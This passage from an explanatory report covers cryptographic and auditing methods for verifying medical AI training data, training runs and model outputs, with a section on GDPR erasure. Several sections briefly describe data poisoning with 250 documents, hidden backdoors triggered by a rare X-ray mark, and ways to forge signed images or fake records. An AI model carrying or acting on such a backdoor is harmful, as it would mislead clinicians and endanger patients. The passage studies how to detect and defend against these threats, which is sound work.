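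A scanner signs whatever reaches its sensor and whatever the operator types, including the wrong patient's name. Allen and colleagues point out that somebody could display an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photograph it with a camera that signs its images. The photograph would have a valid signature. A fraudster could fake a picture of a skin lesion this way in a minute. Faking a CT scan would be much harder, because the fraudster would have to put a convincing object in the scanner or infect the scanner's computer with malware.

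A signature also gives no protection if the receiving software doesn't verify it, so Mirsky's team advised hospitals to check that radiologists' viewing programs do. The hospital should also verify the scanner's signature before removing the patient's name, because de-identification usually invalidates the signature.

### A forged patient record and Alice's oracle

Allen and colleagues imagine a company, MedicaL Inc., that trains a diagnostic model on health records that patients contribute directly. One patient, Alice, logs in to the web portal of her provider, BigHospital, downloads her record as a PDF and uploads it to the company. She could have changed a diagnosis before the upload, or typed the whole record herself. A signature from BigHospital would show that the record came from the hospital unaltered, but the hospital would need to set up a signing system that ordinary web servers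 lack.

The TLS encryption on Alice's connection to the portal, which most websites also use, doesn't prove to MedicaL that a record came from BigHospital. Alice's computer and the hospital's server agree on a secret key for the visit, and both use it to protect what they send. Alice could therefore encrypt a false record with that key, and the result would look just like a message from BigHospital. She couldn't forge a digital signature this way, because only the hospital would have the private key.

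An oracle gives MedicaL evidence that the record came from the portal. Allen and colleagues describe three designs:

| Design | What stops Alice from forging the record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | A protected part of a processor fetches the record and certifies which program it ran | MedicaL has to trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine |
| Split key | Alice and the oracle each hold part of the key, and she must commit to the encrypted record before she can forge one | Better suited to short statements than to large amounts of data |
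| Proxy | The encrypted record passes through the oracle, so she can't substitute another | An attacker who reroutes internet traffic may defeat it |

With protected hardware, Alice names BigHospital's portal, supplies her encrypted login details and chooses which parts of her record to share. The program on that hardware connects to the portal, fetches the record and removes the parts she didn't choose. It then sends the result to MedicaL with a certificate of where it came from. Alice could share her blood tests without her address, or prove only that a test result was above a certain level. MedicaL can enter the hash of what it received in a ledger, with the certificate and the time. BigHospital doesn't have to change anything, and may never learn that Alice exported her record.

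The technology already exists outside medicine. *πCreds* (2026) reports that several cryptographic oracles are in production, and *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (2024) says it is practical today to use oracles to bring private data into machine learning. Allen and colleagues include age and credit checks among their examples of simple uses. Their hospital is imaginary, so we don't yet know how well an oracle would handle a real patient portal and a 200-megabyte scan. Ari Juels, one of the survey's editors, is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, and two of the oracle systems the survey describes are Chainlink products.

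An oracle proves where a record came from, but a record from BigHospital can still contain a wrong diagnosis. MedicaL also has to decide which websites belong to hospitals, because a fraudster could register a site with a plausible name and the oracle would correctly certify that the records came from it. Alice can also mislead the company without forging anything, by sending BigHospital's diagnosis and leaving out a later record in which another hospital corrected it.

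Even so, an oracle would make poisoning harder. In the language-model experiment described earlier, 250 poisoned documents were enough, and one person could probably type up that many fake PDFs in a few days. With an oracle, the attacker would need to get 250 false records into the systems of approved hospitals. Allen and colleagues expect this to limit poisoning, but they list how to measure the benefit as an open research question.

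### Insiders who enter bad data

Suppose the attacker is a researcher at BigHospital who needs a publishable result and adds 300 invented stroke patients to the hospital's system. The hospital would sign their records, an oracle would certify that they came from BigHospital, and the ledger would preserve their hashes. Every check would succeed because the researcher has permission to add records. Honest mistakes, such as the skull among PadChest's chest X-rays, would pass the same checks. Allen and colleagues write that cryptography alone cannot solve the problem of bad content from a trusted source.

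That leaves checks on the content itself, such as the ones that revealed duplicates and a suspicious lack of missing values in the Kaggle tables. Cropping or resizing a picture changes its hash, but the reverse image search that Retraction Watch described can still find a match because it looks for similar pictures.

But forgers can learn from published checks. The synthetic stroke table has some values missing on purpose, so that students could practise dealing with gaps. Someone who wanted to pass off invented patients as real could also leave values out.

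Auditors are harder to fool if they pick patients at random and compare their records with the original appointment lists, laboratory files and bills. If 5% of the patients are invented and the auditor can always recognise them, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one patient in 1,000 is invented, the chance falls to 6%.

A ledger can make this audit more reliable. If the hospital records the root hash of its Merkle tree in the ledger before the auditor chooses the sample, it can't later remove inconvenient patients or alter their records without being caught. Giving the auditor a signed list of hashes in advance would work just as well, provided the auditor is honest.

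Checking data well takes staff time. Dominy contrasts Kaggle with the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada, which employs full-time staff to validate all new data before uploading them.

The threat of being caught may also deter insiders, but only if the ledger identifies them. An entry signed with a key that 40 employees share narrows the search to 40 people. With personal keys, the entry points to one person and fixes the date, although that person can still claim that somebody stole the key or that the error was an honest mistake. Investigators would need other evidence to decide whether the claim is true.

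An employee who discovers a mistake can add a correction, but the original entry stays in the ledger. Software that reads the ledger must therefore check for later corrections, or it will keep using the wrong entry.

### Entries that nobody made

Suppose a diagnostic tool reads the X-rays of 100 patients with lung cancer and finds the cancer in 85 of them. The vendor records the results in a ledger but leaves out ten of the 15 missed cases, so the ledger shows 85 successes in 90 patients, or 94%. All 90 entries are true and all their hashes match, but the tool looks much better than it is.

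Completeness is harder to prove than integrity because the evidence for it lies outside the ledger. A sorted Merkle tree can prove whether a particular X-ray is in the ledger, but not whether the diagnostic tool read another X-ray that nobody recorded. Linking the entries reveals later deletions, but an entry that nobody wrote leaves no broken link. To prove that the ledger is complete, the hospital would have to account for every person and program that could have used the data.

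Numbering can expose some omissions. If the tool numbers and signs each reading, a jump from 4,017 to 4,019 shows that one is missing. Omissions at the end of the day leave no gap, so the tool also needs to sign a daily total. Both checks fail if somebody runs a second copy of the model on another computer. Comparing the ledger with the radiology department's own register would catch more omissions, because anyone hiding a case would have to alter both records.

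The hospital can also require a ledger entry before anyone opens an X-ray. The archive keeps the images encrypted, and a gateway program unlocks one only after the ledger has accepted an entry stating who wants it and why. Someone who has opened an image can still save a copy and later use it for something else, and the ledger would not record that use.

The gateway must have no back doors, so independent experts should audit its code. The hospital then needs evidence that the gateway is running the audited code, which certified hardware can provide. Suleyman and Laurie planned a similar combination to rule out blind spots in DeepMind's Verifiable Data Audit.

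Allen and colleagues explain that whoever operates certified hardware may be able to interrupt a protected program and restore an earlier saved state, after which the program carries on as though the later entries had never existed. Several machines can guard against this by keeping a shared count, or the program can save its latest state to a blockchain. Saving the state this way is one of the better uses for a ledger with outside members, although the survey cites research showing that designers often connect protected programs to blockchains incorrectly.

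Gaps left by hospitals that don't use the ledger will be harder to close. Suppose one in ten hospitals, all the same size, records its X-rays in a shared ledger. Nine out of ten genuine X-rays will have no entry. A developer who rejected every unrecorded image would lose most of the genuine ones along with the fakes, and would train the model mainly on patients from hospitals that could afford to take part.

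## What a record of the data proves about the model

Suppose a ledger accurately lists every X-ray that a developer collected. A hospital that reads it knows where the X-rays came from and who labelled them, and can confirm that nobody has changed them since. The hospital still doesn't know whether the developer trained the model on them, or how the model will behave with patients.

Allen and colleagues address this gap in a list of five misconceptions about blockchains and AI. One is that recording a model's training data and answers on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy, and they cite an IBM blog post as a well-known example. Their criticism is notable because they have more reason to exaggerate what blockchains can do than to play it down. The survey comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a research group with industry funding, and several contributors work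 for blockchain companies such as Ava Labs and Offchain Labs.

### Why true records are not enough

The argument has four parts, and each would stand even if somebody solved the one before it.

A ledger entry for a dataset does not prove that the developer trained the model on that dataset. If a developer records the root hash of a Merkle tree for 100,000 X-rays, the entry is the same whether the developer trains on all of them, trains on only 95,000, or adds 5,000 from another source.

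A model's behaviour depends on the training procedure and the computers as well as the training data, so knowing exactly which X-rays were used is not enough to determine it. The developer decides how far to shrink the images and how many times the model goes through them, and different choices produce different models. Two models trained on the same X-rays could each be right about 900 of 1,000 patients and still disagree about 200 of them, if they are wrong about different patients.

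Training involves chance, so an auditor who knew the whole procedure and repeated it could still get different *weights* (the model's parameters) from those of the original model. Allen and colleagues conclude that checking the weights against the procedure is infeasible "even in principle".

Finally, an auditor who has the weights may still miss a *backdoor*, a hidden rule planted to make a model misbehave on a chosen signal, such as the rare X-ray mark in the earlier example. According to the survey, nobody has a generally effective way to find backdoors.

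This is a strong argument against a ledger that holds only descriptions of data. A ledger that also holds hashes of the code and settings, as the fuller designs do, partly addresses the point about procedure. Developers can also produce evidence of the training itself, but every method requires extra computing or trust in another party.

### Training inside a protected processor

The protected hardware that could fetch Alice's patient record is a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a processor that other programs on the same computer cannot read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what ran inside it. The processor hashes the code and data as it loads them, then signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with the one they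 expected for that program.

Allen and colleagues imagine four hospitals that want to train a diagnostic model on all their patients' records without showing them to one another. Each hospital confirms that the environment is running the agreed program, then sends its records over an encrypted connection. The environment trains the model, releases only the model, and signs a certificate of who contributed and how the training ran. If the certificate includes the top value of each hospital's Merkle tree, it links the ledger's entries to the finished model. Training on pooled records is also simpler than federated learning.

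The main obstacle is speed. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) points out that most of these environments are in general-purpose processors, whereas developers train large models on graphics processors (GPUs), which do that work much faster. It proposes keeping the model and a checking program inside the protected part, sending the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU, and recomputing a random sample of the results.

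Some newer GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protection. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) warn in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that this protection slows training, and that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU can defeat the whole scheme. Attackers have also repeatedly inferred secrets from the side effects of a protected program, such as its timing.

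The hospitals would be trusting the maker of the chip instead of the developer of the model. This is often better, since a chip maker has little to gain from faking one hospital's cancer detector. But for now, organisations that pool patient records mostly rely on ordinary cloud services with access controls and contracts.

### Proving the training mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince outsiders that a calculation was correct without showing them the data. Garg, Goel and colleagues applied the idea to training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. The developer proves that the model came from a stated procedure while keeping the patients' data and the weights private, and nobody has to trust a chip maker.

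The developer first commits to the data and the weights, for example by publishing their hashes, and then expresses every training step as equations. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes one of the main techniques for checking these equations. Much of a neural network's computation consists of very long sums. The checker can verify a sum of a million terms without adding them up, by sending the developer about 20 random challenges, each of which halves the size of the problem. A developer who has cheated will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. Checking takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds, but producing the proof may take the developer a thousand times as long as the training itself.

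*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early proofs of training covered only simple models, such as logistic regression. Garg's team needed 72 seconds for one pass through 262,144 records, not counting a preparatory phase. The restriction to simple models is less limiting in medicine than elsewhere, because many clinical risk scores are logistic regressions.

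Proving how a model was trained is much harder for image models. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) extended proofs to networks with millions of parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, a system tested on an image model with 10 million parameters. An early version took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 small pictures, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) put the time at about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes a step, a proof for a single pass through 100,000 pictures would take 65 days, and developers usually make many passes.

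In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues tested a system called ZkAudit on medical images. They trained small models on 15,557 photographs to distinguish 23 skin diseases. Proving a training step on one image took between 26 and 328 seconds, depending on the model and the numerical precision. At that rate, one machine would need between five days and two months to prove one pass through the photographs. The researchers trained the models in full but only estimated the cost of proving the whole run.

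Their best skin model was right about 38.5% of the test images, compared with 39.0% for a model trained with ordinary arithmetic, so the special arithmetic that the proof requires reduced accuracy only slightly. But a valid proof of training is little evidence of a model's quality, since it would certify this model even though it was wrong about more than 60% of the images.

ZkAudit has a second use that may suit hospitals better. Once a developer has committed to a dataset, outsiders can ask questions about it and get answers with proof that they are correct, without seeing the data. In a test with 1,020 photographs of flowers, the researchers estimated that it would cost $108 to prove that none of them resembled a given picture, or to prove summary statistics about them. A hospital could ask how many training patients were under 40. It could also ask whether any training image resembles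 one of its own test images, which might catch a JPG copy that a comparison of hashes would miss.

Proofs for language models have improved quickly. According to Xia and colleagues, developers can now prove a step of *fine-tuning*, which adapts a finished model to a new task, in two to four minutes on one GPU for models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take about one and a half to three days to prove. The method trains a small add-on and leaves the original model fixed, so a hospital that adapted a general-purpose model to its own notes could prove what it added, but not what text the original model learned from.

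### Repeating the training

A simpler check is to train the model again from the same data and see whether the weights match. Random choices during training can prevent a match, but a developer can reproduce them by saving the *seed*, the number from which a computer generates them. Even with the same seed, the weights can differ between GPUs, which do their sums in different orders and so round numbers differently.

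A computer that rounds to three significant digits can get different sums from the same numbers, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but they do so many additions during training that small differences can grow into a different model.

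Srivastava and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same type of GPU gave identical results, so an auditor could sometimes avoid mismatches by using the same type as the developer. They also made runs match across three types of GPU. The developer's computer calculates with extra digits, rounds each result, and records which way it rounded whenever another GPU might have rounded differently. The auditor's computer then rounds those results the same way. This worked for complete training runs of an image model with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning a language model with 117 million.

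The method lengthened training by 20% to 40% for the developer, and the auditor has to pay for a second training run. The image model's records also took up at least 91 megabytes per step, or about seven terabytes over its 78,200 steps. The auditor needed only about 25 of the recorded choices in each step, so there is room to reduce the storage.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids these records by making every GPU do its sums in the same order. Some of the researchers work for Gensyn, which wants to build a network where customers can rent GPUs without having to trust their owners. With their software, training a language model of about a billion parameters took 67% longer on one type of GPU and nearly five times as long on an older type.

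A referee can settle a dispute over how a model was trained with far less computing than the training took. Suppose two companies train the same model for 8,000 steps and get different weights. Each sends the referee the hashes of 20 saved copies, made 400 steps apart. The referee finds the first copy that differs, and the companies repeat the 400 steps before it, saving a copy every 20 steps. A third round identifies the exact step where the two runs diverged. The referee then recomputes only the first operation in that step on which the companies disagree. The method gives the right answer as long as at least one of the companies is honest.

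The claim that repetition fails "even in principle" is therefore wrong. Allen and colleagues themselves cite both methods in another chapter as ways to make runs match exactly. Repetition is still difficult in practice. Both methods used one GPU at a time, whereas developers train large models on many. The developer also has to save the seed, the order of the data and the software versions from the start, which is too late for tools already on sale. And the auditor needs the patients' data, which many hospitals will not release.

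### Checking the data without repeating everything

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses a statistical test instead. A model tends to do unusually well on examples it has just been trained on, but only for a short time. The developer saves copies of the model during training and states which data came before each one. A checker then looks for the temporary improvement on those data. The developer must also commit to a random seed in advance, which makes it harder to invent a training history afterwards.

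The test takes little computation, and it caught every attack that had defeated an earlier method based on saved copies. But the test is better at showing that a model learned from certain data than at showing that the model learned from nothing else. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that it often missed undeclared additions, such as the 250 poisoned documents in the language-model experiment.

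The most promising recent result for ordinary training is a system that records a fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data after every step. The records form a signed, append-only chain, which is a ledger with only one writer. The system also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, to check that the declared data produce the recorded weights. Outsiders can then check whether a particular item was in the training data, which would help a hospital confirm that a test was external validation.

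Liu and Sharma tried the system on language models with up to two billion parameters, some of them split across two GPUs. In these split runs, the system lengthened training by at most 19%.

If a developer spreads undeclared data over 250 training steps, a check that repeats 1% of the steps has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance is only 1% if all the data is in one step. The simulated attacks were spread evenly through the training, so it is still unclear whether undeclared data in a single step could do lasting harm.

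The checking program also runs on the developer's own computer. It uses disguised code that Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't alter or imitate. Cryptographers have broken similar schemes, so a hospital shouldn't treat the check as a mathematical proof. Liu and Sharma describe a stronger version that would use such proofs but run more slowly.

| Method | Largest model tested | Measured cost | Whom the hospital has to trust |
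|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every training step (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million parameters | 15 to 22 minutes per step | Nobody |
| Proof of fine-tuning (Xia and colleagues) | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the normal time | Nobody |
| Repetition with recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | 1.2 to 1.4 times, plus a second run | An auditor who sees the data |
| Repetition in a fixed order (Arun and colleagues) | 8 billion (fine-tuning) | 2.3 times, for each run | At least one of those who train the model |
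| Fingerprints and random checks (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 1.19 times | The makers of the checking program |

These figures come from different computers and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. With every method, the hospital still relies on whoever supplied and labelled the original data.

### Faults that survive honest training

If a certificate of training shows that the developer used only the declared data and code, any backdoor must come from the data, the code, or an older model that the developer started with. But if a contributor hid poisoned X-rays among the declared data, every method in the table would still certify the training as correct. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against data poisoning. Shortcut learning can also occur in a certified model.

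A developer can instead prove how well the model performs. In Liang and colleagues' proposed method, an auditor first decides how to score the model, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test cases, and the developer runs the model on them and proves the score without revealing the weights. The developer therefore can't tune the model to the test cases or leave out the failures.

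The researchers timed proofs of the main calculations that language models perform when reading 512-token texts. The proofs took between 41 and 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. At 131 seconds each, proving the results for 1,000 short patient notes would take about a day and a half. Proof time doesn't depend on how long the original training took.

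Liang and colleagues call this a proof of training, but it provides no evidence about the training data. It may still be more useful to a hospital choosing a tool, because the hospital mainly wants to know how the model does on patients like its own. The developer sees the test cases, so the hospital would have to remove identifying details from its patients' notes and use new cases for the next test. The test could also miss a backdoor if none of the cases contained its signal.

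### What an entry about one patient shows

A ledger can also record a model's answers, for example that model X found no cancer on scan Y. Allen and colleagues point out that such an entry doesn't prove that model X produced the answer. A vendor could save money by running a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one it advertises, and customers would find this hard to detect. Even if model X did run, its answer may be wrong and the patient may have cancer.

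Proving how a model produced one answer is much easier than proving a whole training run. Xia and colleagues cite a system that took just under 15 minutes to prove how a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. They also list a company, Attestable, that has reported proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that speed, the proof for a 400-token radiology report would take about eight seconds.

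Trusted execution environments can also certify individual answers, but hospitals can't easily buy this yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon rent out protected computing, but neither offers it through the standard interfaces for querying the AI models on their main platforms.

The vendor doesn't have to prove every answer. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full proofs suit occasional audits and that sampling is better for large volumes. Suppose a vendor secretly uses a cheaper model for one X-ray in ten. Each evening, after the day's answers are in the ledger, the hospital picks five at random and asks for proofs. It has a 41% chance of catching the vendor on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. As in the audit of patient records, the ledger makes the vendor commit before the sample is chosen.

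Allen and colleagues describe a check that takes even less computation. The vendor commits to the model's internal calculations, and the hospital inspects a random path through them, which adds only milliseconds. This can reveal that the vendor swapped the model, but it may not catch a vendor who invents the internal calculations.

After a patient is harmed, investigators can run the model again on the archived scan and compare its answer with the original entry, as in the earlier case of the missed lung cancer, so they may not need any of these proofs. They should allow for rounding, because a tool that flags cancer at a score of 0.5 might give 0.4999 on one GPU and 0.5001 on another. A large mismatch would suggest that something other than model X had run.

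### What the hash of a model secures

A hash of the model's weights gives a narrower assurance, but it is reliable and cheap. If a trial's organisers publish the hash, a hospital can confirm that its copy of the model is the version they tested. The hospital can then apply the trial's results to that copy, provided it uses it in the same way and on similar patients. Allen and colleagues consider this a good use for a blockchain, and compare it to the public logs that help people detect false security certificates for websites.

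The check is fast. Arun and colleagues took about 15 seconds to hash a language model with eight billion parameters and the extra data used to train it. The hospital's software could so repeat the check every time it loads the model, and not start if the hash is wrong.

A model with a matching hash may still be bad, because the trial may have been poor or the model may have a backdoor. A hash of the weights also covers only part of a diagnostic tool. Suppose the tool flags an X-ray when the model's score is above 0.5, and an update raises the threshold to 0.7. The weights and their hash stay the same, but the tool now misses every cancer that scores between 0.5 and 0.7. The published hash should therefore cover the whole package, including the software that prepares the images, the threshold and, for a language model, its standing instructions.

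The hospital also needs the files to compute the hash itself, which it can't do if the model runs on the vendor's servers. In that case, it needs a certificate from protected hardware or a mathematical proof. Otherwise, it has to trust the vendor about which model is running.

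## Whether the ledger must be a blockchain, and how it deals with privacy and deletion

Checks on a model's training or answers rely on earlier ledger entries, so they are worthless if someone has secretly replaced those entries. A blockchain is one way to prevent this, but simpler kinds of record offer much of the same protection, and one of them would be enough for most groups of hospitals.

Suppose four hospitals called North, South, East and West train a shared model to read chest X-rays, and North keeps the record of which images each hospital used. In round 12 of training, North used 5,000 X-rays with wrong labels. A year later, the model has missed several cancers, and North's managers would like to change the record's entry for that round.

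### Four ways to keep the record

| Kind of record | Who could falsify it | Who would notice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary database log | North | Somebody who happens to have an old copy | Almost nothing extra |
| Signed log with outside timestamps | North, if it prepared a second version at the time | Anyone who checks an altered log against its timestamp | A small fee, or none |
| Transparency log | North, if nobody saves and compares its signed values | Any hospital that saved an earlier value | Running the log, and some of the monitors' time |
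| Blockchain | Two or more of the four hospitals working together | An honest member who compares copies with another | A server, keys and staff at every hospital |

Passwords and backups protect an ordinary log from outsiders and most employees, but not from managers who can tell the database administrator what to change.

With outside timestamps, North hashes its log every night and sends the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. An altered version of the March log would then have no timestamp from March. In the 1990s, before Bitcoin existed, a company called Surety began printing a hash of its customers' records in the *New York Times* every week, so anyone trying to hide a change to the records would also have had to alter the copies of the newspaper in libraries. A newer service, OpenTimestamps, puts hashes in Bitcoin's blockchain, which lets a hospital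 timestamp its log on a blockchain without running one.

A timestamp proves that a log existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. North could have timestamped two logs on the same night in March and later shown whichever suited it. To do this, North would have needed to know in March what it might want to hide.

Manik, Islam and Wang (2025) make a stronger claim for blockchains in *SlideChain*, arguing that any weaker design would fail to guarantee that the records can be audited. They had AI models describe 1,117 lecture slides about medical imaging, put a hash of each description on a blockchain, and then detected every description they altered. But their blockchain was a test version on a local machine, with no independent members, so the detection depended entirely on the hashes. A signed list of hashes with an outside timestamp would have caught the same alterations.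 It would also have been faster than their system, which registered about one slide a second and would need 12 days to register a million X-rays one by one.

### Certificate transparency

The best working example of a public ledger without a blockchain protects websites. When a browser connects to a hospital's website, it relies on a certificate in which a company, called a certificate authority, confirms the site's public key. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Somebody used a Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, and Google did not know for weeks that the certificate existed.

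Engineers at Google responded by designing certificate transparency. One of them, Ben Laurie, later helped to plan DeepMind's audit ledger. An authority sends each new certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to add it, usually within a day. Chrome and other major browsers reject a certificate unless it has such promises, normally from at least two logs run by different organisations. An intruder must therefore publish a false certificate for it to work in these browsers.

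Each log is a Merkle tree whose operator regularly signs the top value. Independent monitors download the new entries and warn website owners about certificates they did not order. The monitors also ask for a *consistency proof*, a short proof that no earlier entry has changed. DeepMind later planned to offer hospitals the same kind of proof.

In 2015 the logs showed that a certificate authority owned by Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec said they were tests. After further problems, browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether. The logs had only exposed the mistake, and the exposure mattered because browser makers could punish Symantec for it.

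A dishonest operator could still show different trees to different people. Somebody could expose this only by comparing signed top values and finding two that no consistency proof can reconcile. Comparing values is difficult among billions of browsers, but four hospitals could email one another their values every evening.

A log can also be damaged when its operator is honest. In 2021 a single flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware fault, made one of DigiCert's logs inconsistent with a value DigiCert had already signed. Outside monitors noticed, and DigiCert stopped adding certificates to that log. In an ordinary database, an administrator could have corrected the bit without telling anyone.

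If North ran such a log for the four hospitals, it could not quietly replace the entry for round 12. South, East and West would each have an earlier value signed by North, and any of them could take it to court. The log would also be small, growing by about 730 megabytes a year if each hospital added 1,000 entries of 500 bytes a day.

### A trusted referee, or none

DeepMind planned a log of this kind for patient data. Suleyman and Laurie decided against a blockchain because hospitals and national bodies could verify the log, and because blockchains waste power. By some estimates, the world's blockchains could use as much power as Cyprus.

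The argument about waste doesn't apply to four hospitals that vote on entries, because they need only ordinary servers. The argument about institutions is much stronger, provided the verifier is independent of the dispute. The Royal Free trust would have been a poor choice as the only verifier of DeepMind's ledger, because it was accused of sharing records unlawfully.

The case for a blockchain is strongest when the participants are rivals who accept no common referee. Allen and colleagues consider resistance to censorship the most distinctive kind of availability that blockchains offer. Suppose West wants to record a complaint that North's X-rays are duplicates. If North runs the log, it can refuse the entry or repeatedly claim to have lost it. On a blockchain, West could send the complaint to South or East instead.

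North could also change the order of new entries before signing them. If West withdraws its data at 9:00 and a training run starts at 9:05, North could enter the withdrawal second and claim it arrived too late. Members of a blockchain agree on one order, and a smart contract can act on it at once, for example by refusing to register the run. A transparency log only provides evidence afterwards. Shahsavari and colleagues favour blockchains but list scaling, energy use and compliance with medical regulations as unsolved problems.

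If the four hospitals belong to one national health service, they have little reason to use a blockchain. A national body can run the log, the hospitals can monitor it, and the health service can discipline a hospital that cheats. A blockchain would add three more servers to maintain without solving any problem these hospitals have.

Now suppose the four are private hospitals in different countries that compete for the same patients. No regulator has authority over all of them, and none of them would let another keep the record. A blockchain would protect them against one cheating member, but each new block needs three votes, so two members could stop it by refusing to vote. The hospitals would also still need somebody to decide what happens to a member caught cheating. Rivals who have signed a contract to share a model have usually agreed on a court or an arbitrator too, so they may already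 have a neutral party to settle disputes.

Even these rivals could copy the web's solution. North and West would each run a log, and every hospital would send its entries to both. If North refused to record West's complaint, it would still appear in West's log. A blockchain is worth its cost only if the hospitals also need one agreed order of events and rules that take effect automatically. It is hard to say how much more a blockchain would cost. Allen and colleagues complain that decentralised AI projects have concentrated on showing that they work, and have done too little to compare their costs with those of centralised ones.

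A blockchain is also poorly suited to storing confidential data. Allen and colleagues point out that blockchains don't provide confidentiality by themselves and that every member has a copy. A hospital that monitors a transparency log can save only the top value, which reveals nothing about any patient.

### The right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to ask an organisation to erase their personal data. However, a hospital can refuse to erase an X-ray that the law requires it to keep in a patient's medical record, and research is partly exempt. The right is strongest when a patient's consent was the only legal basis for putting her X-ray in a training set and she then withdraws that consent.

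This conflicts with an append-only record. The current guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, adopted the final version on 7 July 2026.

Under the EDPB's guidelines, organisations should generally keep personal data off a blockchain, and technical impossibility doesn't excuse a failure to erase data. If the designers didn't plan for deletion, the organisation may have to delete the whole blockchain. Anyone who wants to put personal data on a blockchain should document why it is necessary and what the alternatives were. The EDPB prefers permissioned blockchains, and recommends other tools where a project doesn't need a blockchain's strong protection against changes.

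Critics objected to this preference during the public consultation, and some said the guidelines would "ban Bitcoin". EDPB (2026) kept its position because responsibilities are easier to allocate on a permissioned blockchain. This allocation matters for the four hospitals because a patient who wants her data erased needs to know which of them has to do it.

Privacy rules protect staff as well. If a radiographer signs entries with a personal key, the public key can identify her and is then personal data. A hospital can reduce the problem by putting a code in the ledger and keeping the list that matches codes to names elsewhere.

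### Why a hash can be personal data

Hashing a seven-digit patient number hides almost nothing, because an ordinary computer can hash all ten million possible numbers within seconds and find the match. Nobody could guess an X-ray this way, but somebody who has a copy can hash it and search the ledger for that hash. An insurer with a copy of a woman's X-ray might find its hash in an entry for a lung cancer study and learn something she never disclosed.

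To prevent this, the hospital adds a *salt*, a long random number that it keeps secret, to the X-ray before hashing it. The insurer can't compute the same hash without the salt. Each X-ray needs its own salt so that the hospital can destroy the salts for one patient and still check the other patients' X-rays.

The guidelines treat even a salted hash as personal data, so a ledger that stores salted hashes is still subject to data protection law. Once the hospital has deleted the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the X-ray, as long as the salt never leaked and the hash method remains unbroken.

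A recent court ruling makes the position of the other hospitals less clear. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them (Joshi, Brookes and Young, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, 2026). The Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation follow the same approach (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). A salted hash might therefore be personal data for North, which has the X-ray and the salt, and anonymous for West, which has neither. The blockchain guidelines do not distinguish between holders of a hash in this way. North should assume that the GDPR applies, and West would be unwise to treat the hash as anonymous on the basis of draft guidelines.

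Some designs put the encrypted X-ray itself on the blockchain and treat destroying the key as deletion. This is the riskiest method. All four hospitals would keep the encrypted image, and none could be certain that nobody had saved the key. The EDPB considers encrypted personal data to still be personal data, and warns that even the best encryption will eventually fail if the blockchain lasts indefinitely.

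A *cryptographic commitment* binds the hospital to one X-ray without revealing it. The EDPB concludes that a *perfectly hiding* commitment is useless to anyone once the hospital has deleted the X-ray and the secret needed to open the commitment. No amount of computing power would recover the X-ray from it. However, such a commitment could in principle match any X-ray, and only a hard mathematical problem stops the hospital from finding a second one that fits. If somebody solves that problem, the hospital could pass off a different X-ray as the original, though patients' privacy would still be protected.

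The EDPB prefers to keep even hashed personal data off the blockchain. If an entry about a patient is necessary, it favors a commitment, a keyed hash (which uses a secret key much as a salted hash uses a salt) or a pointer to data stored elsewhere. A Merkle tree fits this advice fairly well, because the salted hashes can stay at the hospital and only the top value for the whole collection goes into the ledger.

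### After a scan is deleted

Suppose the earlier Merkle tree of eight X-rays used salted hashes and the third patient withdraws her consent. The hospital deletes her X-ray and its salt but keeps the hash H3, which is now a meaningless 32-byte number. Anyone checking the fourth X-ray needs H3 to calculate the top value, which still matches the ledger. The other seven X-rays can still be verified, as can the fact that there were once eight. But nobody can now prove what the third X-ray showed or whether its label was right.

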